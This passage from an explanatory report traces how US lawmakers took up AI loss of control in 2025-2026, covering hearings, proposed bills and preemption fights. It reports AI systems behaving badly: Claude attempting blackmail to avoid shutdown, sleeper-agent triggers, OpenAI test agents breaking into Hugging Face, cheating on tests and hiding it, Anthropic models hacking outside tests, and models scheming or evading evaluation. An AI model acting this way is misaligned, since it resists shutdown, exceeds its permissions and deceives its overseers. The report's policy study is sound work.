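Clark was also cautious about legal duties. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk systems should have to be verified by an outside party. Clark said it was too early to decide, because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. In July 2023 his colleague Dario Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory testing and suggested 2025 or 2026 as a target. Like Altman's OpenAI, Anthropic asked for less regulation in 2025 than it had two years earlier, though its position had changed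 much less and it still wanted a federal law.

### What the members asked

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, raised loss of control before any witness spoke. He played a clip that he said came from the film *The Matrix* and described it as showing humanity fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called this a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. Most definitions of AGI do not require it to be able to act without human intervention.

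Krishnamoorthi then said that China was trying to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". Within a few sentences, he had moved from a rogue army that nobody controls to AI controlled by the Chinese government. These are different problems, and the second calls for keeping technology out of China. But Krishnamoorthi went on to say that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe", which would restrict American companies as well.

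Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, mentioned an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being turned off. He asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark told him not to worry, because companies did this research and published it. Clark thought the severe risks came from Chinese models, whose faults Americans might never hear about.

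Dunn asked whether a Chinese system could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said yes. Researchers at Anthropic had shown that a developer can train a model to seem harmless until a trigger word or phrase appears. He estimated that one of the company's teams would need a month to check a single model for such a "sleeper agent". "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a second post on Congress, thezvi supported publishing the research but pointed out that it did not explain why Dunn shouldn't worry.

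Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted a "Geneva convention-like agreement" to limit what adversaries might do with AI at the extremes. He was much less worried about whether the United States would follow it. Mahnken said the world was very far from an agreement because nobody knew how AI would develop. Beall suggested starting with nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. He said superintelligent machines might be as far above people as people are above snails, and then Moulton's time ran out.

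Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent AGI or superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. She had spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and power grids, and she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

Johnson said that what members had heard "has scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked whether it was risky to have data centres outside the United States.

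Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who was not afraid of superintelligence, said the first country to reach it would probably become the superpower of the 21st century and set the rules for everyone else. He asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison. Clark said it was partly misleading, because private companies rather than the government had built the leading systems. But he thought it had been right to concentrate the wartime project's resources in the United States, and he wanted the most powerful AI developed there too. Torres then criticised Republican plans to end tax credits for clean energy, saying AI needed the electricity.

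### How both messages fitted into one hearing

Torres and Tokuda disagreed about whether the first country to build a superintelligence would control it. Torres assumed it would, and Tokuda asked what would happen if it could not. If Torres is right, the sensible policy is to build one first, but if the country might lose control, building it first could simply mean being the first to have an accident.

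Nobody at the hearing had to choose between the two fears, because a Republican worried about China and a Democrat worried about extinction could support many of the same measures. Export controls on chips would help the United States keep its lead and keep dangerous systems away from a government that did not test them. Better security at laboratories would stop Chinese spies and possibly a rogue model. Federal testers could look for Chinese sleeper agents and for American systems that resisted being switched off.

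Beall offered another way to combine them. He told the committee that the two countries' relative speed was what counted. If the United States slowed China down, it could keep its lead without going as fast as possible itself. The plan works only if export controls slow China, and Beall conceded that the controls were slow to take effect and had glaring gaps. It also requires Americans to use part of their lead to work on safety when the time comes, which a member of Congress who had promised to win the race might find hard to support.

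The agreement would therefore last only until someone proposed a measure that would slow American companies, such as a moratorium on training, limits on AI that designs its successors, or a treaty with Beijing. Apart from Beall's narrow dialogue and Moulton's convention, such measures hardly came up.

That week, Transformer's newsletter *Washington is waking up to AGI* called the questions "unthinkable just months ago" and noted that Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had recently written about AI in a similar spirit. It compared the new interest to the burst of concern in spring 2023 and predicted that this one would last longer, but acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking. thezvi found most of the hearing to be rhetoric about beating China, but quoted the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's view that it was still the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held.

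The claim is hard to defend if it refers to depth, because Bengio, Russell and Amodei had given a Senate subcommittee a fuller account of the problem in July 2023. But only one of the four senators who spoke that day, Blumenthal, had pursued it. In June 2025, four of the fourteen members who questioned the witnesses, two from each party, talked about machines acting beyond their operators' control. They were still a minority of one committee, and Beall and Clark had raised the subject with them that day.

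### The fight over state laws

At the end of the May hearing, Cruz had asked the four witnesses whether they would support a "10 year learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation. Altman wasn't sure what the phrase meant, but liked the idea of one light federal approach. Smith was more definite and said giving the federal government the lead would help the industry grow.

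House Republicans were already writing the idea into a large budget bill. As thezvi noted, the Energy and Commerce Committee's part of the bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models or systems, except laws that made AI easier to deploy. There was no federal standard to replace the state rules. The bill, which also contained President Trump's tax cuts, passed the House in May by a single vote.

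Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes. But each provision must have a real effect on the budget, and a ban on state laws does not obviously have one. Under Cruz's version, states that regulated AI would therefore lose access to federal broadband funds.

The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, at first accepted this and then reopened the question of how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition covered only a new fund of $500 million, but opponents feared it could apply to an existing programme of about $42 billion. Transformer observed that if only the smaller sum were at stake, California and New York might regulate AI anyway.

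On 25 June, days before the Senate vote, members of the China committee argued about the ban. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether a patchwork of state laws would hold the country back. Beall agreed that thousands of state bills would slow it down, but said the public wanted guardrails and that ideally a federal law would replace the state ones. He warned that if an accident happened first, Congress might overreact, as he thought it had with nuclear energy.

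Clark connected the issue to the speed of progress, saying that very powerful systems were coming within a few years and that, without a federal framework, "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level". A ten-year ban would have continued for about eight years after the date he forecast. Moulton, who had invited this answer, opposed the ban for a more traditional reason. He said Congress was only now recognizing the dangers of social media, 20 years late, and could learn from what states tried first.

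Among elected opponents, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, made the clearest argument based on AI's unknown future capabilities. She had voted for the bill in May before discovering the provision, which she said she would have opposed had she known about it. In a June statement, she said that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. Her point was that nobody should give up the power to respond to something they could not foresee. She made it without predicting superintelligence, so people who disagree about AGI can all accept it.

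Most other opponents had more familiar reasons. Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, and her state, Tennessee, had passed a law against AI copies of performers' voices. Hawley and Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, thought states should be free to try their own rules. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, led a group of Republican governors who objected to the federal government overruling them. Democrats such as Cantwell emphasised consumer protection and the threat to broadband money.

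On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the ban, with exceptions for laws protecting children's safety and people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the agreement the next day, after critics said its wording would still undermine those laws. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

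The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the provision once it was clear that he would lose, so not all 99 senators opposed limiting state laws. The vote shows that a promise to beat China was not enough to pass a measure that also threatened children's safety laws, the music industry and the powers of Republican governors. It was not a vote about loss of control, which few of the senators had mentioned.

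Later in the year, Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption by adding it to the annual defence bill, but failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so preemption remained a question for Congress.

### Loss of control in the text of a bill

On 29 September Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defined loss of control. The main headings of their 2023 framework had not mentioned it.

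Under the bill, loss-of-control scenarios include those in which a system breaks the rules its designers set, pursues goals they did not intend, or undermines the means of supervising it and shutting it down. The senators also defined "scheming" as a system deceiving its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. To count as a superintelligence, a system would need long-term autonomy, superhuman performance, and the ability to change itself in ways that might get round human control.

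The definition of scheming describes behaviour that a tester can look for, so no one has to prove that a machine has intentions in the human sense. Other parts of the bill are looser. Almost any software sometimes does something its designers did not intend, and the bill left the Department of Energy to decide which cases were serious.

The bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which would include the largest models but leave out most small companies. The Energy Department, whose national laboratories already handle classified work on nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over code, training data and the model itself.

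Anyone who released an advanced system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. This would be a severe penalty for a small firm but not for the largest ones, which would lose more from being ordered not to release the product.

The programme was less strict, however, than the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023, which could have refused a company a licence. A company would have to submit its model to testing, but the bill set no score that the model must reach. If the testers found that a system tried to avoid shutdown, they would report the result, and the company could still release the system as long as it had cooperated.

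The two senators left the decision about permanent oversight for later, asking the department to use the test results to recommend a system to Congress within about a year. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill named nationalisation of AI companies as a possibility. By contrast, most of the Commerce Committee's witnesses had asked the government that same year not to interfere with them.

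The bill also covered Hawley's older concerns. The incidents testers had to look for included damage to civil liberties, competition and the job market, as well as loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure. Someone who cared only about workers could support the bill, just as someone who cared only about China could support export controls. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz had the most say over whether it would get a hearing, and it had not left the committee.

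Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act on 25 June, telling the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that he was still working on it. The bill would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He called both requirements common sense.

Each requirement is difficult to turn into law. People disagree about values, and a court would need to know whose values counted and how a company could show that its system shared them. Laws for people rely on punishments such as prison, which can't be applied to a program, so somebody else would have to be liable when it broke them. thezvi agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody knew how to ensure either result. If the law took effect before anyone knew how, it would amount to a ban on releasing AGI. Krishnamoorthi seemed to accept this when he said that no such system should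 be released until people knew it was safe, but he did not call it a ban.

### Sanders widens his argument

Bernie Sanders came to superintelligence through his usual subject, the power of the rich over working people. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's health and labour committee published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They produced the estimate by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work AI could do, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. Sanders proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replaced workers with machines.

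By the end of the year he was also talking about loss of control of AI. In November he discussed the dangers of AI in public with Geoffrey Hinton. In an article for the Guardian in early December, he listed questions that Congress was neglecting, about jobs, democracy, privacy, children's emotional lives and war. The last question was whether superintelligent AI could escape human control and threaten the human race. He attributed the fear to very knowledgeable people and did not say how likely he thought it was.

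Later that month Sanders called for a halt to building new data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. A halt would have slowed every kind of AI, including the harmless kinds, and left companies free to use the data centres they already had. But it targeted the supply of computing power, which Altman and Clark had each described to Congress as one of the industry's most important needs. Unlike almost everyone at the two hearings, Sanders said that American companies should slow down, whatever China did.

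## 2026: incidents, resignations and proposals to ban superintelligence

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives and academics called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked them whether the country, in its AI race, "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an AP report reprinted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes the meeting in detail.

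Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall, who had described two races with China to a House committee the year before, warned that the United States could lose its edge if Congress did not act on the main national security concerns.

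Many members were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently announced but would supply only to selected customers. The company said Mythos could get past ordinary cybersecurity and break into banks, government agencies and large firms. Members had some reason to be cautious about this claim, since Anthropic benefits from advertising how powerful its products are, although it was also limiting its own sales. In 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked senators to prepare for what models might do in two or three years, but this warning was about a model that already existed.

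Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped AI would cure diseases but did not trust Congress to set sensible limits in time. He imagined looking back in ten years to find that "the house is on fire". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared there would be "a revolution on our hands" once AI began to affect people in his district.

Other members raised more familiar subjects, such as fake pornographic images, energy use and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a military AI system might reach its own moral conclusion and refuse to let American forces use lethal force, which would also be a loss of control. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

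### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) Chris Painter, who runs the AI evaluation non-profit METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

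The agents were looking for answers to help them complete their assignment. They acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors and tried to hide it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had left a test and hacked another organisation.

For years, witnesses had told Congress that a machine with a badly specified goal might do harm that nobody intended. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said so to a House committee in 2018. The incident at OpenAI was an example, though a limited one. The agents went beyond the boundaries of the exercise, but OpenAI had asked them to practise hacking.

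Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to remain able to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and had earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

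Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the OpenAI agents had escaped from a structured test.

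The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House that summer, comes closer. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also require companies to report incidents and undergo independent audits. The power over internal use matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before selling it.

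On 10 August Greg Casar, Delia Ramirez and 17 other House Democrats wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to demand immediate public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They wrote that the incidents "may be the canary in the coal mine" and complained that Anthropic had not noticed its models' attacks for months (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They also included a paragraph on job losses, so a member could have signed the letter mainly on behalf of workers.

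The signatories included Ro Khanna, who had asked in 2025 about outside verification of risky systems, and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who had spoken at the April roundtable about energy and the war with Iran. No Republicans signed the letter, and Johnson did not need to answer it.

### Coxon's resignation

On 3 September Bernie Sanders announced he would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in the development of advanced AI. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The same day, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. In 2016 he had told Ted Cruz's subcommittee that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away".

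Five days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months there, giving up his shares. He posted that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two colleagues who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that developers believed this. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, then called for urgent action.

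Coxon had revealed an opinion held inside the industry, not a new experiment or a hidden accident, and members had heard similar opinions before. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, and the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders had done so in 2024. Few members attended those hearings, whereas Coxon's post went viral. A communications adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* said that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher.

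Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Khanna wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked for urgent talks with China about testing and safety limits. Beall and Seth Moulton had found little support for that idea in 2025. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that AI needed to flourish.

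Some members doubted Coxon. "I think he's wrong," the senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Cruz and David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, shared posts with questions about whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

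Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that no AI company was on the programme. Senators at Chuck Schumer's first closed forum in 2023 had listened to Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg. Sanders's three speakers were all worried about those men's products, so senators would hear a narrower range of views, but from people with less commercial interest in AI.

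### Cruz and Klobuchar look for a narrower bill

Cruz had treated the danger lightly in 2016 and led opposition to strict rules in 2025. On 9 September 2026 he said on the television programme *The View*, "This is scary stuff". He and Amy Klobuchar hoped to make progress on a bill she was writing about catastrophic risks, including nuclear and biological threats that AI might worsen. The bill would require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

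Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who largely decides which bills reach the floor, joined the negotiations. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive and that the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November elections (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

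Senate negotiators were also debating whether to place a "duty of care" on developers. The commerce secretary could then ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty can adapt as the technology changes because the law does not have to list every precaution. But someone must decide what is reasonable for a system that even its developers do not fully understand.

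John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their year-old testing bill. But on 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was almost gone. The House had returned on 14 September with four working days left before its members went home to campaign.

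Many of the members behind these proposals had been concerned for years. Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, Blumenthal had spoken that July about machines that resist being turned off, and Kennedy had asked Altman about people who might use AI "to kill all of us". Bill Foster, who was lobbying with Lieu for a select committee in the House, had asked in 2018 whether Congress had enough technical expertise for AI. Khanna and Moran had taken part in the June 2025 hearing on China and superintelligence.

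Crane, Luna, Gallego and Casar were newer to the debate. None of them had questioned witnesses at Blumenthal's 2023 hearings or at the 2025 hearing on superintelligence. Klobuchar attended in 2023 but asked about election fakes and scams. She came to the subject of catastrophic risk through a more ordinary interest in regulating technology, and Sanders through an interest in workers.

### Johnson and Trump resist

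Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress raced into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to meet with the leading AI executives instead, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Casar and his colleagues had also asked to hear from the executives, but in public and under oath.

Johnson was defending a pace of AI development that the heads of three leading companies said was too fast. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the rate at which they made models more capable, and Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed. In 2025 Altman and Cruz had both warned against heavy regulation.

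President Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Eight days later he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He partly meant that government documents should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not seem to know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning. The remark still showed that he opposed restraint, and he told the assembly that he would not "stifle growth".

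Trump was less consistent than these statements suggest. He had earlier said he favoured kill switches, and in late September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord was voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

Schumer, now the Democratic minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the AI bills already in committee, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Neither chamber passed any of those bills before the elections.

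### The text of the ban

Sanders and Casar released their bill on 23 September. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also halt work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy those systems.

The department, advised by a board of scientists, would monitor frontier systems throughout their development. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The government would also have to seek international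 agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

This went much further than Altman's 2023 proposal for licences, which assumed that a company could get one, and further than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which set no test that a system had to pass. In May 2025 Senator Brian Schatz had assured Cruz that nobody, even among Democrats, wanted to require approval before release. Sixteen months later, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus and a former presidential candidate wanted to require it.

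The bill's definition of superintelligence would determine how much it banned, but published descriptions of that definition differ. Sanders and Casar's summary includes systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams quotes a definition that requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secure systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Some models already in use in 2026 might be illegal if any one of those abilities were enough, while requiring all of them would probably limit the ban to much more dangerous systems.

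Casar said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Beall had named almost the same thing in 2025 when Moran asked him where the red line should be. Recursive self-improvement is a more definite thing for regulators to look for than intelligence in general. But AI already helps people write the code for new models, so a regulator would have to say how much human involvement a project needs to be legal.

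Several people who worked at AI companies supported the bill as individuals. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

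### The "rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September, a week after the bill's release, Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". His subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee was already investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He had sent Altman 16 questions about it and invited him to testify, but Altman declined.

The break-in gave members a case to examine, which earlier hearings on loss of control had lacked. Painter told them that the agents had found ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He said the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger aim. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, described models that knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Hawley and Blumenthal had called this behaviour "scheming" in their 2025 bill.

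#### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and now led a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. He told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like these, and that there was about a 50 percent chance they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

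He compared people's current role to that of managers with AI employees. After full automation, he said, people would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the AI to explain what it was doing. The group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand members, and he expected future groups to be hundreds of times larger.

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives three reasons why developers may soon be worse at noticing that a model has the wrong goals. Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Their written reasoning, which researchers can read for signs of trouble, is becoming less informative. Models are also getting better at hacking, which could help them hide evidence.

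Hobbhahn supported the second point. When Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was neither entirely in English nor fully understandable.

Kokotajlo's 50 percent was a personal estimate, and he said it was unclear when the companies would succeed. His two requests did not depend on the exact date. He wanted much more openness about incidents, since OpenAI had given METR six days on its premises and let it investigate only one incident. He also wanted the companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. He suggested cutting the share from about half, according to recent estimates, to 10 percent, with the rest going to customers and safety work. This would slow the part of the work he feared most without a total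 ban, but the government would need to see how companies used their computing power.

#### Who should pay

Hawley summed up his own remedy as "if you break it, you pay for it". He had argued for a right to sue since May 2023, and the break-in gave him an example with a known victim and a company that could afford to pay.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing law might not be enough. A company might already be liable for harm caused by its negligence or a defective product, and state and federal bans on unfair practices could also apply. But criminal law often requires proof that a person intended the act, and no person had intended the attack on Hugging Face. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which does not require victims to prove that the company was careless, for cases where an AI agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

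Ohm expected that there would otherwise be years of "confusing case law". One case had begun the day before, when a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the break-in. The group did not seek money but asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

#### Whether to slow down

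Gary Peters, who had spoken about road safety at the first AI hearing in 2016, now said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". He said rapid progress was dangerous, but a slowdown could put the United States behind if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," though she also wanted stronger safeguards.

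Gallego questioned that assumption, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would allow rogue agents "to go crazy" in an economy it controls so closely. Even if China wants to control its agents for this reason, it would not necessarily slow its research. Ernst was predicting how Beijing would respond to an American pause, which nobody had tried.

Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos was more concerned with people who misuse AI. He said AI made attacks on power and water systems faster and easier but was not producing new methods of attack. He described an AI-assisted attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Many small American utilities had neither the staff nor the money to monitor their networks properly.

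### The elections and the Nvidia hearing

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own. It would let the government block a model, with a judge's approval, if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state laws, a step Democrats had resisted.

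On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They would hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll does not distinguish fear of superintelligence from fear of higher electricity bills. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) attributed the campaign's tone to the cost of living and perceived corruption.

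House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. Moran, Don Beyer and the California Democrat George Whitesides became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members joined. The caucus would investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and help write bills. The newly elected members of Congress included Scott Wiener, who had written several of California's AI laws, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who wanted to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

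Democrats disagreed about who should do the work. John Hickenlooper asked for a select committee in the Senate because, he said, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything". Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, but he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Some incoming House committee leaders also objected, to protect their own authority. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not taken a side.

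The year's last big AI hearing, on 3 December, was about China. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's advanced chips had reached Chinese buyers despite export controls. Senators also asked about his relationship with a customer's former executive, whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (CBS News, *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*), but said he did not believe this customer had diverted any.

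Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". He meant that a country would win, and he did not raise the possibility that nobody would control machine intelligence. "Losing this race is not an option," he said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used Huang's conduct to argue that Congress should regulate technology companies more generally.

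Senators of both parties were angry with Huang, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The parties had not reached similar agreement on safety. The same week, Sanders told the Senate it was "insane" to continue building technology that many experts thought people could not control. He wanted AI development treated as a national emergency, according to WPXI.

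### The bills in December 2026

By early December none of the main proposals had become law:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Require audits and incident reports; allow emergency suspension | Trahan was rewriting it, without Obernolte's agreement so far |
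| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Require a means of shutdown; allow federal shutdown orders | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Require federal testing | Sponsors sought a vote in September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Chris Murphy | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue operators and developers | Under discussion for the next Congress |
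| Catastrophic-risk bill | Klobuchar, Cruz, Thune | Require testing with government experts | In draft by mid-October |

A dispute over preemption threatened the partnership behind the FRONTIER Act. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reporting and transparency about risk. Trahan's new outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lieu also wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan planned to add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Khanna was preparing a bill to prohibit models capable of it until the government had safeguards in place.

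Lieu hoped to pass his kill-switch bill before Congress ended on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills would lapse. In the new Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto", and Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto if every member voted.

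## How large the shift was, by the available counts

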